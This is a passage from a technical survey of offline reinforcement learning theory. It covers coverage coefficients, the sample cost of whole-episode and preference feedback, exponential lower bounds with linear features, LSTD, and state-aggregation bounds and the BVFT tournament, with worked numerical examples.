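The condition is that no entry of M⁻¹V exceeds a constant K₁ in absolute value. The function R(f) · p(f)ᵀM⁻¹V then has the required averages. It never exceeds HK₁ in absolute value when rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the weights in p(f) add up to 1. If the target and behaviour policies are the same, every entry of M⁻¹V is 1 and the function is the total future reward. The condition fails if the futures in the log don't distinguish the hidden states well enough.

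Belief coverage concerns the past. A belief is the vector of probabilities of the hidden states given the history. Belief coverage requires vᵀB⁻¹v ≤ K₂, where B is the average of (belief)(belief)ᵀ over the log and v is the average belief under the target policy. If histories always reveal the hidden state, the left side is the mean squared density ratio of the hidden states.

For example, suppose there are two hidden states and the logged histories fall into two equally common groups, each with its own belief. If the target policy always produces histories from one group, then vᵀB⁻¹v = 2, however long the histories are. An estimator can pool data from histories with the same belief, just as it can pool data from paths through the same state.

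Under both conditions, and with suitable function classes, the error in the estimated return is at most of the order of

H²(K₁ + 1) √( K₂L log(N/δ) / n ),

where L bounds the ratio for a single action and N is the product of the sizes of the two function classes. This is polynomial in H if K₁ and K₂ are. The cases in which Zhang and Jiang show that the constants are small are quite special, such as identical policies or histories that reveal the state. The theorem also evaluates one given policy and doesn't search for the best. If the target policy has a memory, the coverage condition gets much harder to meet as the memory holds more information, which they call the "curse of memory".

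### Feedback on whole episodes

Some logs record every state and action but only one score for the whole episode. Jia and colleagues call this outcome supervision, as opposed to process supervision, which gives a reward for each step. Outcome supervision might seem to require trajectory coverage, since each score belongs to a whole trajectory.

Their method looks for the reward function whose totals best fit the recorded scores by least squares. It then fills in the missing rewards and passes the data to an ordinary offline algorithm. Let f(τ) be the error in the estimated total for episode τ. The main lemma states that, up to a constant and logarithmic factors,

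E under π of f(τ)² ≤ H³C · E under the log of f(τ)²,

where C is the state-action coefficient for π. So the cost of whole-episode scores is polynomial in H.

The proof uses the Markov property again. Suppose many logged episodes pass through some state. Given that state, what happened before is independent of what happens afterwards, so the variance of the total error is the sum of the variances of the two parts. If the total error is always small, each part must be nearly constant across these episodes. The reward estimates can still be wrong by 5 before the state and by −5 after it, but these errors cancel in almost every episode through the state, including episodes that combine the beginning of one logged path with the end of another. States where this fails are rare in the log, and they are at most C times as common under the target policy as in the log.

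In the one-state example with 20 decisions, we can calculate the worst case exactly. The squared error under the target policy is at most H + 1 = 21 times the mean squared error on the log. The lemma's factor H³C is 16,000, and trajectory coverage would give a factor of about a million.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study the case where each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the whole-episode score is correct on average. Their algorithm is pessimistic, meaning it chooses the policy with the best lower confidence bound, so the data need to cover only the optimal policy. With realizable and complete function classes, it needs about H⁴C/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms. They also prove that H⁴/ε² episodes can be necessary even when C ≤ 2, transitions are deterministic and each step has one state and two actions.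 The known lower bound with a reward for each step is H³/ε², so they conclude that learning from whole-episode scores instead takes more episodes by a factor of H.

A rough calculation suggests that this factor depends on how noisy the scores are. In the model, a score can have noise of order H, so n episodes measure the effect of each action to within about H/√n. Errors of this size at all H steps add up to H²/√n, which is the rate in the theorem. If the noise in a score were only the sum of H independent errors of order 1, it would be of order √H, and the same calculation would give H³/ε² episodes.

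Ren and Xie also consider logs that record only which of two episodes someone preferred. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring an episode with return R₁ to one with return R₂ is 1/(1 + exp(−λ(R₁ − R₂))), where λ measures how sharply people distinguish returns. Because returns can differ by up to H, the resulting bound contains a multiplier that grows exponentially with H for fixed λ. It is about √2 · e^(λH/2)/λ when λH is large, which is 31,000 for λ = 1 and H = 20. Ren and Xie treat this multiplier as a constant of the preference model when they describe the guarantee as preserving the leading dependence on H. The guarantee is polynomial in H if λ shrinks as 1/H, and the multiplier is about 3.2H when λ = 1/H.

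Jia and colleagues get a similar factor of e^(2V), where V is the largest possible return, and attribute it to the Bradley–Terry model rather than to their proof. When one episode is much better than another, people almost always prefer it, so their choice gives little information about how much better it is.

### All-or-nothing outcomes

Whole-episode scores can have an exponential cost when the score isn't a sum. Ren and Xie consider an all-success outcome, which is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. The goal is to maximise the probability of complete success. They prove that the expected loss of any learner with n episodes can be at least

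¼(1 − n · 2^(1−H)).

Getting below 1/8 therefore takes at least 2^(H−2) episodes, or 262,144 for H = 20. The bound holds with deterministic transitions and C ≤ 2.

This can happen, for example, when the learner must find a hidden binary code. Suppose an episode has H = 20 steps, with one state per step, and a step succeeds if the action matches that step's digit. The log records only whether every step succeeded. If actions are chosen uniformly at random, the state-action ratio is 2 at every step, but on average only one episode in 2ᴴ succeeds, and each failed episode rules out only one code. If the log recorded the success of each step, one episode would reveal the whole code. If it recorded the number of successful steps, each episode would give one linear equation in the 20 unknown digits, so about 20 suitably different episodes would be enough.

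This problem is closely related to the combination lock. To write the all-success outcome as an ordinary sum of rewards, the state has to include whether any step has failed so far, which the log doesn't record. If the state included this, the density ratio at the last step would be 2ᴴ. The coefficient is only 2 because it omits the part of the state that makes the problem hard.

Ren and Xie give a guarantee that is polynomial in H, C and two further coefficients, κ and χ, for outcomes that can be computed backwards one step at a time. For two candidate reward functions, κ is the mean squared difference between their rewards, summed over steps, divided by the mean squared difference between their outcomes. It is large when different rewards lead to nearly the same outcomes. χ is defined the same way, with one-step backups in place of outcomes. In the hidden-code problem, two codes that differ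 in one digit give different outcomes only if all the other actions are correct, so κ is at least 2^(H−1).

A large κ doesn't always mean that learning is hard. With ordinary total rewards, adding a constant to every reward at one step and subtracting it at another leaves all totals unchanged, so κ is infinite if the reward class allows such shifts. But the shifts don't change which policy is best, and Ren and Xie prove that about H⁴C/ε² episodes are enough in this setting.

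## Is it enough for the data to cover every feature direction?

If values depend on a few known features, data that vary in every feature direction are enough for ordinary regression but not for offline reinforcement learning. Without Bellman completeness, the number of records needed can still grow exponentially with the horizon. Features do help, because they connect the values of different states, so records of some states help to predict the values of states that the log lacks. In a combination lock without such features, a log that never reaches the last states contains no information about them, because nothing connects their values to those of other states.

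### Linear value functions and the covariance matrix

A linear value function has the form Q(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ, where φ(s, a) is a known vector of d features and θ is a vector of d weights that the algorithm must learn. A table is the special case with one feature per state-action pair, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. The features are usually scaled so that φ has length at most 1.

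The feature covariance matrix of the data is

Λ(D) = E under D of φφᵀ.

For a direction u of length 1, uᵀΛ(D)u is the mean square of φ · u over the data. Its smallest value over all such u is σ, the smallest eigenvalue of Λ(D). In Che's example with two features, if the data points gather around a line, σ is close to zero and the data contain little information about the perpendicular direction. Feature coverage means that σ is not too small. σ can't exceed 1/d, because the mean squares in d perpendicular directions add up to at most 1.

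Suppose the learned weights differ from the true ones by u. The error at any pair, recorded or not, then satisfies

(φ · u)² ≤ |u|² ≤ (1/σ) · uᵀΛ(D)u,

and uᵀΛ(D)u is the mean squared error on the data. With the best possible σ, the squared error is therefore at most d times the average on the data, everywhere. Least squares with n records and noise of variance 1 has a mean squared error of about d/n, so no pair has a squared error much above d²/n. For a single decision, this solves the problem even when the density ratio is infinite.

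### An error that doubles at every step

This argument fails for longer horizons, as Wang, Foster and Kakade proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020). They assume that the Q-function of every policy is linear in the features and that σ has its best possible value, 1/d, at every step. Even so, estimating the return of a given policy to within a constant can require on the order of (d/2)ᴴ records.

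For d = 8, each step of the construction has four ordinary states and a fifth state, which we can call the hub. There are two actions, "join" and "stay". From any ordinary state, "join" leads to the hub of the next step, and "stay" leads to the same ordinary state one step later. An episode that enters the hub never leaves it.

Each of the eight features corresponds to one pair of an ordinary state and an action. The hub's four "join" features equal 1/2 and its others equal 0, so a linear function must give the hub half the sum of the four "join" values, which is twice their average.

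Ordinary states pay nothing until the last step, when they pay 1 or −1 at random with a mean of r. The hub's rewards make its value exactly twice that of joining from an ordinary state. For H = 4 and r = 1/16, the values are:

| Step | Value of joining from an ordinary state | Reward in the hub | Value of the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
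| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

At step 4, both actions end the episode. The value of staying depends on the policy, but a linear function can always fit it because each ordinary state has its own feature for staying.

Episodes start in the hub, so every policy has a return of 1. If r were 0, the hub's rewards and the return would be 0 too. The data contain equal numbers of records for the eight ordinary pairs at each step, which gives σ = 1/8, but none for the hub. The learner can therefore distinguish the two cases only by the rewards at the last step. Telling a mean of 1/16 from 0 takes on the order of 16² = 256 rewards. With 20 decisions, the mean is 2⁻²⁰ and the learner needs about 4²⁰, or a trillion, rewards, although the environment has only 100 states. For general d, the hub multiplies values by √(d/2) instead of 2.

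An error in the hub's estimate doubles with each regression. Suppose the estimate at step 4 is 0.135 instead of 0.125. At step 3, the regression target for joining is then 0.135 in all four ordinary states. The fitted function doubles this and gives the hub 0.27 instead of 0.25, so the error grows from 0.01 to 0.02. It reaches 0.04 at step 2 and 0.08 at step 1.

The least-squares estimate for the hub is unbiased. With n records per step, its standard error is √(8/n) at the last step and 2ᴴ⁻¹ times as much at the first, so its variance grows exponentially with the horizon. For H = 20, reducing the standard error at the first step to 1 takes about two trillion records per step. This is the same order as the lower bound, so plain least squares is about as good as any method on this problem.

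The same difficulty affects finding a good policy. Wang, Foster and Kakade add an initial choice between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and entering the construction. Choosing correctly requires knowing whether the return from the construction is 0 or 1.

### What the theorem leaves open

The hub is missing from the data, so the density ratio is infinite. The theorem shows that feature coverage can't replace a bounded ratio when the class is only realizable. It doesn't settle whether a bounded ratio would be enough. Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, adds that better data would make such problems easy. If the data had the same number of records for each of the 200 state-action pairs, the learner would see the hub's rewards directly, the first of which is about 0.5 or 0.

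Wang, Foster and Kakade also give a construction in which a single behaviour policy generates the data, which answers the objection that no real log would contain every ordinary state and never the hub. The log now includes the state that serves as the hub, but never the action that the target policy takes there. All rewards come at the last step, and the noise is in the transitions instead of the rewards. The number of records needed still grows exponentially with H, though here only the target policy's Q-function has to be linear. The bound can't apply to every policy in this case, because the log is always enough to evaluate the policy that generated it.

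### Completeness stops the multiplication

The construction is realizable but not Bellman complete. In the example with the estimate of 0.135, the correct backup for the hub at step 3 is its reward plus the estimate, or 0.125 + 0.135 = 0.26, which is still off by only 0.01. But no linear function has the value 0.135 for joining from each ordinary state and 0.26 in the hub, because its value in the hub must be twice the average value for joining, or 0.27. The rewards are set so that the true values fit this pattern, but the backed-up values stop fitting it if the next step's estimate has any error.

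Under completeness, the backup of every linear function is linear, so the difference between the fitted function and the backup is also linear and the regression argument applies to it. If the root mean square of this difference on the data is at most ε, the difference is at most √d · ε at every pair, including pairs missing from the data. Taking a backup never increases the largest error at the next step, so the errors add up to at most H√d · ε. For d = 8 and H = 20, this bound is about 57ε, whereas the construction multiplies an error at the last step by 2¹⁹, or about 500,000.

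Without completeness, limited distribution shift can also be enough. At each step, Wang, Foster and Kakade compare Λ(D) with the covariance matrix of the features one step after the data, when the target policy chooses the next action. Let Cₕ be the smallest number for which Cₕ Λ(D) is at least as large as the second matrix in every direction. Their bound for least squares contains the product of all the Cₕ. Like the product of action ratios in importance sampling, this product stays small only if every factor is close to 1. In the construction with d = 8, half of the records at each step lead to the hub, so each Cₕ is at least 4 and the product is at least 4ᴴ.

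### Discounting makes the problem harder

*A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) gives an example with only two states and one feature in which no amount of data makes learning possible. State A leads to state B with no reward. State B leads back to itself and gives an unknown reward r at every step. The feature is γ in A and 1 in B, and the data come only from A.

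The value of B is r/(1 − γ) and the value of A is γr/(1 − γ), so the value function is linear with θ = r/(1 − γ). The covariance matrix is the single number γ², which is close to its maximum of 1 for γ near 1. But the Bellman equation at A is γθ = 0 + γ · θ, which holds for every θ. With d separate copies of the two states, the same happens for d features, with σ = γ²/d.

In a finite-horizon problem, the recursion starts from a known value of zero after the last step. Wang, Foster and Kakade's construction would therefore be easy if the records were exact, because the recursion would have no error to multiply. A discounted problem has no last step. Amortila and colleagues note that this difference challenges the common view that one setting can be translated into the other by setting H to about 1/(1 − γ).

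A single record from state B would solve their problem. Zanette rules out this remedy in a larger problem. Someone who knows the whole family of possible environments, but not which one is real, chooses the state-action pairs for the log, and the learner gets the exact reward and transition probabilities at each of them. For some families with linear Q-functions, the log still has to contain at least

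γ√d · [1/(2^2.5 (1 − γ))]^((d−1)/2)

pairs. For γ = 0.99 and d = 20, that is about three trillion. Zanette summarises the growth as roughly (1/(1 − γ))ᵈ, but the exponent in the explicit bound is (d − 1)/2. The growth is exponential in the number of features, and for a fixed d it is polynomial in the effective horizon.

The reason is that a record provides information about a different direction from the one the log's designer chose. If a pair with features φ leads to a pair with features φ⁺, the Bellman equation is

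(φ − γφ⁺) · θ = r.

A record measures θ in the direction φ − γφ⁺, rather than φ as in ordinary regression, and the environment determines φ⁺. Even when the records have perpendicular φ, their differences φ − γφ⁺ can all be perpendicular to some direction w, which leaves θ unmeasured along w. This requires φ · w = γφ⁺ · w for every record. Since φ⁺ has length at most 1, that is possible only if φ · w ≤ γ. At γ = 0.99, a record therefore guarantees a measurement along w only if its φ is within about 8 degrees of w. Because w isn't known in advance, the log needs a record near every possible direction, and the number of records required grows exponentially with d.

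A learner that can choose its actions based on what it has already observed needs far fewer records. In one of Zanette's problems, the agent can take a sure return of 1/2 or choose an action vector a, whose value is a · w in some environments and 0 in others. The rewards are the same in both kinds of environment unless a points almost along w, but the transition probabilities always depend on a · w. An online learner can find w by trying d actions and then test for the reward with one more.

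### Comparing Bellman errors instead of densities

Under completeness, feature coverage works, but σ is a crude measure because it ignores where the target policy goes. A density ratio C(π) is crude in another way, since it allows for an error of any shape. Jiang and Xie describe two coefficients that compare only the Bellman errors that functions in the class can have. For a policy π with Bellman operator T^π, the squared version is

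C_sq(π) = max over f of E under π of (f − T^π f)² / E under D of (f − T^π f)²,

where the average under π is over its discounted occupancy. The averaged version squares the mean error under π instead of averaging the squares:

C_avg(π) = max over f of [E under π of (f − T^π f)]² / E under D of (f − T^π f)².

It is at most C_sq(π), which is at most C(π). Either can replace C(π) in the earlier bound for Bellman residual minimisation, because that bound used the density ratio only to compare these errors.

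With linear functions and completeness, every Bellman error has the form φ · u. Writing Λ(π) for the covariance matrix and φ̄ for the mean feature vector under π's occupancy, we get

C_sq(π) ≤ max over u of uᵀΛ(π)u / uᵀΛ(D)u, and

C_avg(π) ≤ φ̄ᵀ Λ(D)⁻¹ φ̄.

The first bound is the largest eigenvalue of Λ(π)^(1/2) Λ(D)⁻¹ Λ(π)^(1/2). It is finite if the data cover every direction that the policy's features use. The second bound only requires the data to cover the direction of the policy's mean feature vector.

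Suppose the workshop machine has an adjustable speed x, where 0 is normal and 1 and −1 are the extremes, and the features are 1 and x. In the log, 99% of the records are at normal speed and 0.5% are at each extreme, so Λ(D) is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01. The target policy spends half its time at x = 0.5 and half at x = −0.5.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Density ratio C(π) | Infinite |
| Bound from σ alone | 200 |
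| Bound on C_sq(π) | 25 |
| Bound on C_avg(π) | 1 |

The density ratio is infinite because the log never contains the speeds that the policy uses. The bound from σ is the largest squared length of a feature vector, 2, divided by 0.01. It must hold even for policies that always run at an extreme speed. C_sq is smaller because this policy stays closer to normal speed. C_avg is smaller still because an error in the slope makes the estimate too high at one speed and too low by the same amount at the other, and the two errors cancel in the predicted return. The cancellation helps only with the return, and Jiang and Xie point out that learning the shape of the Q-function requires coverage in the squared sense.

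If the class allowed Bellman errors of every shape, C_avg would become the mean squared density ratio and C_sq would become the maximum ratio. Jiang and Xie state that both would become the mean squared ratio, but C_sq reaches the maximum when the error is nonzero only at the state-action pair with the largest ratio.

Covering every feature direction can be a stronger demand than a bounded density ratio. When each state-action pair has its own feature, σ is the probability of the rarest pair in the data, so 1/σ is at least the number of pairs, even though C(π) can be close to 1 in the same problem.

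The matrix forms are valid only under completeness. In the hub construction with d = 8, they equal 8 at every step, but the ratio in the definition of C_sq is infinite at step 3. This is because the estimate that led to 0.135 and 0.27 at that step has zero Bellman error on the step's logged pairs and an error of 0.01 in the hub.

### Solving for the fixed point directly

Least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTD) evaluates a policy without completeness. Instead of repeating regressions, it solves for the weights that another round of regression would leave unchanged. They satisfy Aθ = b, where

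A = E under D of φ(s, a) [φ(s, a) − γφ(s′, π)]ᵀ and

b = E under D of φ(s, a) · r,

and φ(s′, π) contains the features of the next state with π's action. If π's Q-function is linear, its weights θ^π solve this system. If A is invertible, they are the only solution. With estimates Â and b̂ from a finite log, the error in the solution θ̂ satisfies

|θ^π − θ̂| ≤ ( |b − b̂| + ‖A − Â‖ · |θ̂| ) / σ(A),

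where σ(A) is the smallest singular value of A, the least factor by which A can change the length of a vector. The differences in the numerator shrink as 1/√n.

The two-state example in which fitted Q-iteration diverges shows the advantage. With the values w and 2w and evenly split data, A is the single number

½ [1 · (1 − 2γ) + 2 · (2 − 2γ)] = (5 − 6γ)/2,

which is −0.35 at γ = 0.95. Since b = 0, LSTD returns the correct answer, w = 0.

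*A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (2022) proves that invertibility of A is strictly weaker than the stability condition that fitted Q-iteration needs. It also proves that when A is not invertible, no estimator in a broad class of linear estimators that includes both methods can find the value function, even with unlimited data. In Amortila and colleagues' two-state problem, A = γ(γ − γ · 1) = 0.

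For on-policy data, the condition has a clear meaning. Suppose D is π's stationary distribution. Then φ(s′, π) is distributed like φ(s, a), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

uᵀAu ≥ (1 − γ) uᵀΛ(D)u

for every u. So σ(A) is at least (1 − γ)σ, and feature coverage is enough.

Jiang and Xie describe the understanding of σ(A) as very limited when the data come from another policy. In the two-state example, σ(A) is hard to read as a measure of coverage because adding data from a missing state can make a solvable system unsolvable. If a share p of the data comes from the first state and γ = 0.95, then A = 0.2 − 1.1p. With data from the second state alone, A is 0.2. It falls to zero at p = 2/11, where LSTD fails although both states are in the data and no density ratio exceeds 5.5. A is largest in magnitude, at −0.9, when all the data come from the first state.

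Jiang and Xie also note that σ(A) depends on how the analyst writes the features. Listing a feature twice makes σ(A) zero, and multiplying all features by 10 makes it 100 times as large.

Invertibility doesn't remove the exponential dependence on the horizon either. We can write the hub construction as one linear system, with γ = 1, by combining the weights for all steps into a single vector. The system's matrix A is invertible because exact records determine all the values, but its inverse contains the repeated doubling. For d = 8 and H = 20, σ(A) is at most 1/(8 · 2¹⁹), or about one in four million, so the error bound for LSTD also grows exponentially with H.

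## Can the cost be exponential when the coefficient is small?

The number of records needed can be exponential in the horizon even when the coefficient is small, if the function class is realizable but not Bellman complete. The hub construction did not settle this question because its density ratio was infinite. In 2019, Chen and Jiang conjectured that no algorithm could always find a good policy using only a realizable class, a bounded all-policy coefficient C, and a number of records polynomial in C, the horizon, 1/ε and the logarithm of the class size.

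### Records of states that no policy reaches

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, proved the conjecture with a problem that needs only three steps. At the start, a safe action leads to a certain reward of 3/8, and a risky action leads to one of a large number of middle states. From there the process moves at random to a win (reward 1), a loss (reward 0) or a third end state, Z. Only the choice at the start matters. The environment is one of two kinds:

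| | Kind 1 | Kind 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of middle states that the risky action can reach | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of a win from a reachable middle state (otherwise a loss) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from an unreachable middle state (otherwise a loss) | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of every middle state | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The safe action is best in kind 1 and the risky action in kind 2. The log consists of separate records. Half are spread evenly over all the middle states, reachable or not, and the rest come from the start and every end state except Z. No policy reaches Z, so the all-policy coefficient is still only 16.

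The learner can infer almost nothing about the kind from this log. In both kinds, a record from a random middle state shows a win with probability 1/8, Z with probability 3/8 and a loss with probability 1/2. The reward at Z would identify the kind, but the log has no records of it. The learner could also look for a middle state that appears twice, once as the result of the risky action and once with its own outcome, but with S states, such pairs become common only when the log has on the order of √S records.

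The theorem is for the discounted version, in which the end states repeat forever. For any S ≥ 9 and any γ between 1/2 and 1, there are environments with at most S states, two actions and C ≤ 16, and a class of two functions that contains the Q-function of every policy. Any algorithm given at most ∛(S − 5)/20 records has an expected loss of at least γ²/(32(1 − γ)) in at least one of these environments. For γ near 1, that is about 3% of the largest possible return. A machine with 40 on-off sensors has about 10¹² states, so at that size 500 records can't guarantee a smaller loss. The limit on C, the size of the class and the horizon stay the same as S grows, so no guarantee that depends only on those three can hold.

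The extra data on unreachable states makes this problem harder, which Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. If the log covered only the reachable middle states, a few dozen records would be enough to tell whether wins happen a quarter or half of the time. A learner that could choose its own actions could also find out by taking the risky action a few dozen times.

Completeness fails because backing up the Q-function of one kind of environment in the other kind can produce a function outside the class. The Q-function of kind 1 assigns 1/3 to Z. Backing it up in an environment of kind 2 gives 1/2 to reachable middle states and 1/6 to unreachable ones, so the result depends on which states are reachable. A complete class would therefore need a separate function for every possible set of reachable states. The logarithm of its size would be proportional to S, and so would the number of records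 required by the guarantee for fitted Q-iteration.

This difficulty arises only when transitions are random. When they are deterministic, a single record of a state-action pair gives the exact Bellman backup of any function at that pair. The learner can then measure each candidate's Bellman error directly, and Foster and colleagues note that realizability and a bounded coefficient are enough for efficient learning.

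One could object that no real log contains states that nobody can reach. Foster and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem in which the data come from a mixture of distributions that policies produce. They replace Z by another layer of middle states, then another, so that policies reach the final Z with a probability that halves with each layer. For a coefficient of at most C, where C ≥ 64, the number of records needed is at least of the order of

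min{ S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1−γ)) }.

This is exponential only if C grows too. The middle term is 4 at C = 64 and reaches a million at C = 640. Jia, Rakhlin, Sekhari and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* that the log contains only the first two steps of each episode, and that the proof relies on hiding the rest.

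### Merging states that look the same

Jia, Sekhari and colleagues explain these lower bounds in terms of states that a learner cannot tell apart. Suppose every function in the class gives two states the same values, and there are so many states that the log rarely contains the same one twice. The learner then has no basis for treating the two states differently, so it may as well merge them.

Let g and g′ be groups of merged states, and let the target policy π take a single action in each group. The merged process moves from g to g′ with probability

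P̄(g′ | g) = Σ D(s, π(s)) · P(g′ | s, π(s)) / Σ D(s, π(s)),

where both sums run over the states s in g. This is the average transition probability, weighted by how often each state appears in the log with π's action.

The merged process gives the correct return for π. Realizability means that π's true Q-function is in the class, so all states in a group have the same value under π. Averaging their Bellman equations with the weights above gives the Bellman equation of the merged process. However, in the merged process π can visit groups at steps when it never visits them in the original process. The aggregated coefficient C̄ measures coverage in the merged process. It is the largest ratio, at any step, of the probability of a set of groups under π in the merged process to the share of records that are in the set and have π's action. Only sets with merged probability at least ε count, because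 rarer ones hardly affect the return.

In Foster and colleagues' problem, all middle states have the same value, so they form one group. The merged process moves from this group to Z with probability 3/8, although no policy can reach Z. The log has no records of Z, so C̄ is infinite, while C is 16.

A version of Jia, Sekhari and colleagues' example shows how the ratio grows from step to step. A machine is new, used or scrapped, and there are 20 decisions about how to run it. The target policy always overloads the machine, which turns a new machine into a used one and a used machine into scrap. The operator who produced the log overloads it with probability 1/400 at each decision and otherwise uses it lightly. Light use scraps the machine with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Scrapped machines stay scrapped. At the start, 47.5% of machines are new, 2.5% are used and 50% are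 scrapped.

Suppose the function class can't distinguish new machines from used ones. At the first step, 95% of the machines in the merged group are new, so overloading seems to leave a machine in the group 95% of the time, even though no machine survives two overloads. The share of new machines falls slowly, to about 88% by the end, because light use affects both kinds of machine equally and overloading is rare.

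| Step | Group under the target policy, in reality | Group under the target policy, merged | Group in the log | Merged density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 400 |
| 2 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.25 | 760 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 1,430 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.001 | 107,000 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.086 | 0.000001 | 34 million |

The last column includes the factor of 400 for the rare action. Its values grow by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 at every step because the group shrinks by half in the log but only slightly in the merged process. The original all-policy coefficient is about 14,300, reached at step 2. With 40 decisions, the original coefficient is about 120,000 and the merged one about 130 trillion, if the starting shares and the overload rate follow the same rules (1/H of the machines outside scrap start as used, and the operator overloads once in H² decisions). In general, the original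 coefficient grows as H³ and the merged one exponentially.

The learner can't ignore step 20. If new and used machines have equal values at every step, raising the value of a machine in the group at step 20 by 1 would raise the return by 0.086. In the real process, the rewards of used machines at earlier steps would have to make up the difference, but the learner can't identify those rewards. It therefore needs records of overloading at step 20, which occur in about one episode in 400 million.

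Jia, Sekhari and colleagues turn this into a general lower bound. They convert any process, data distribution and grouping into a family of evaluation problems with a realizable class of two functions and the same coefficient C, up to a constant. They replace each state with a large block of observations, so the same observation almost never appears twice, and add three states per step. Estimating the target policy's return to within ε then requires on the order of C̄/ε records, up to logarithmic factors. For the machine example, this number is exponential in H for any ε up to 1/15, even though a single behaviour policy produced all the data.

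### Whole episodes don't always help

The argument so far treats the records of different steps as separate draws. With whole episodes, the learner could look for machines that the operator overloaded twice in a row. This happens in about one in 160,000 pairs of decisions, and every such machine ends up as scrap. Under the merged process, about 90% of those that were new or used before the two overloads would still be in that group afterwards.

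Jia, Sekhari and colleagues remove this clue by inserting K − 1 extra steps before each original transition. At an extra step, one action keeps the state unchanged, and the other replaces it with a fresh draw from the log's distribution for that stage. The behaviour policy chooses each action with probability 1/2. With K = 11, the chance of no fresh draw before a given original transition is only 1 in 1,024. After a fresh draw, the state is independent of the earlier states, so the episode contains little more information than separate records would. The target policy always keeps the state unchanged, so its return stays the same, and the coefficient at most doubles.

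The resulting theorem answers a question that Foster and colleagues left open. Evaluating a policy to within ε/(16H) can take a number of episodes exponential in H, even when the data consists of whole episodes from one behaviour policy, there are only two actions and two functions, and the coefficient is of order H³. In the example underlying the theorem, the coefficient is polynomial in H for every policy, not just the target policy.

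This exponential dependence on the horizon has a different cause from the one in the combination lock, where the log almost never contained the states that mattered. Here the log covers every state that the target policy visits, but the class doesn't separate states with different futures. Merging states doesn't always increase the coefficient. If all states at each step form a single group and the logged action is always the target policy's, C̄ is 1, whatever C is.

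### A tournament between value functions

We can also use merging to learn. Suppose the optimal Q-function is constant within groups of state-action pairs that we know in advance. Regression then averages the targets in each group, so with discounting, repeated regression converges, as it does with nearest neighbours. It converges to the optimal Q-function if the log covers every group. This doesn't require completeness, but the right groups depend on the function we want to learn.

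*Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) avoids this problem by comparing candidate functions two at a time. For candidates f and f′, its method, the batch value-function tournament (BVFT), groups together state-action pairs that have the same value of f and the same value of f′. It then applies the Bellman backup to f, averages the result within each group, and measures the root-mean-square difference between these averages and f on the logged data. The score of f is the largest such difference over all rivals f′, and BVFT picks the candidate with the lowest score.

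If f is the optimal Q-function, its score is zero with unlimited data. If f is wrong, the candidates it is compared with include the optimal Q-function. On the groups for that comparison, the averaged backup leaves only the optimal Q-function unchanged, so f gets a positive score.

Suppose the candidates in the two-state example where fitted Q-iteration diverged are (0, 0) and (1, 2), with γ = 0.95 and the data split evenly between the two states. The second candidate gives the states different values, so each state forms its own group. The backup of (1, 2) is (1.9, 1.9), which differs from it by 0.9 in the first state and 0.1 in the second, giving a score of 0.64. The correct function, (0, 0), has a score of zero, so the tournament picks it.

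Xie and Jiang presented this as breaking the barrier that Chen and Jiang had conjectured. Their guarantee, however, needs a bound on Munos's one-step coefficient instead of the all-policy coefficient, and Foster and colleagues' problem has no such bound because the log doesn't cover Z. Jia, Sekhari and colleagues show that C̄ never exceeds the one-step coefficient for state-action pairs. They also adapt the tournament to policy evaluation and prove that

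n = O( C̄ H⁶ log(|F|/δ) / ε⁴ )

records are enough for a class of |F| functions, where C̄ is now the largest aggregated coefficient over all pairs of candidates, with a smaller cut-off of ε²/H². Together with the lower bound of C̄/ε, this makes C̄ the quantity that determines the worst-case cost of evaluation when the class is only realizable. The two bounds still differ in their powers of H and ε. The fourth power of ε arises because real candidates rarely take exactly equal values, so the method has to round them, which gives about 1/ε² groups.

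Computing time limits the tournament to small sets of candidates. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which uses BVFT to choose among trained models, gives a running time on the order of m²n for m candidates and n records. A hundred candidates and a million records take about 10¹⁰ operations, which is easy. A function class with ten weights and a hundred settings for each has 10²⁰ members, too many to compare every pair.

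### When every policy has linear values

Whole episodes do help if the class satisfies a stronger condition. In *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024) assume that every policy's Q-function is linear in d known features and that the all-policy coefficient is at most C. They prove that getting within ε of the best return takes on the order of C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states.

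Linear values for every policy don't imply completeness. Suppose both actions in some state have value 1. One gives a reward of 1 immediately, and the other gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to a state with value 0.5. Since the two actions' values never differ, they can have identical features. If the estimate for the later state is 0.6, the correct backups are 1 and 1.1, and no function of the features can produce both.

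But in a state like this, the choice of action doesn't matter. The range of a state is the largest difference between the values of two actions there, under any policy. Weisz, György and Szepesvári showed in work on online learning that completeness holds once the learner skips all states with a small range, and Tkachuk and colleagues use this result. When states are skipped, the regression target is the sum of the logged rewards up to the first state that isn't skipped, plus the estimated value of that state. Skipping states with a range of at most α lowers the return by at most Hα. The method needs whole episodes because separate records don't show what happened after a skipped state.

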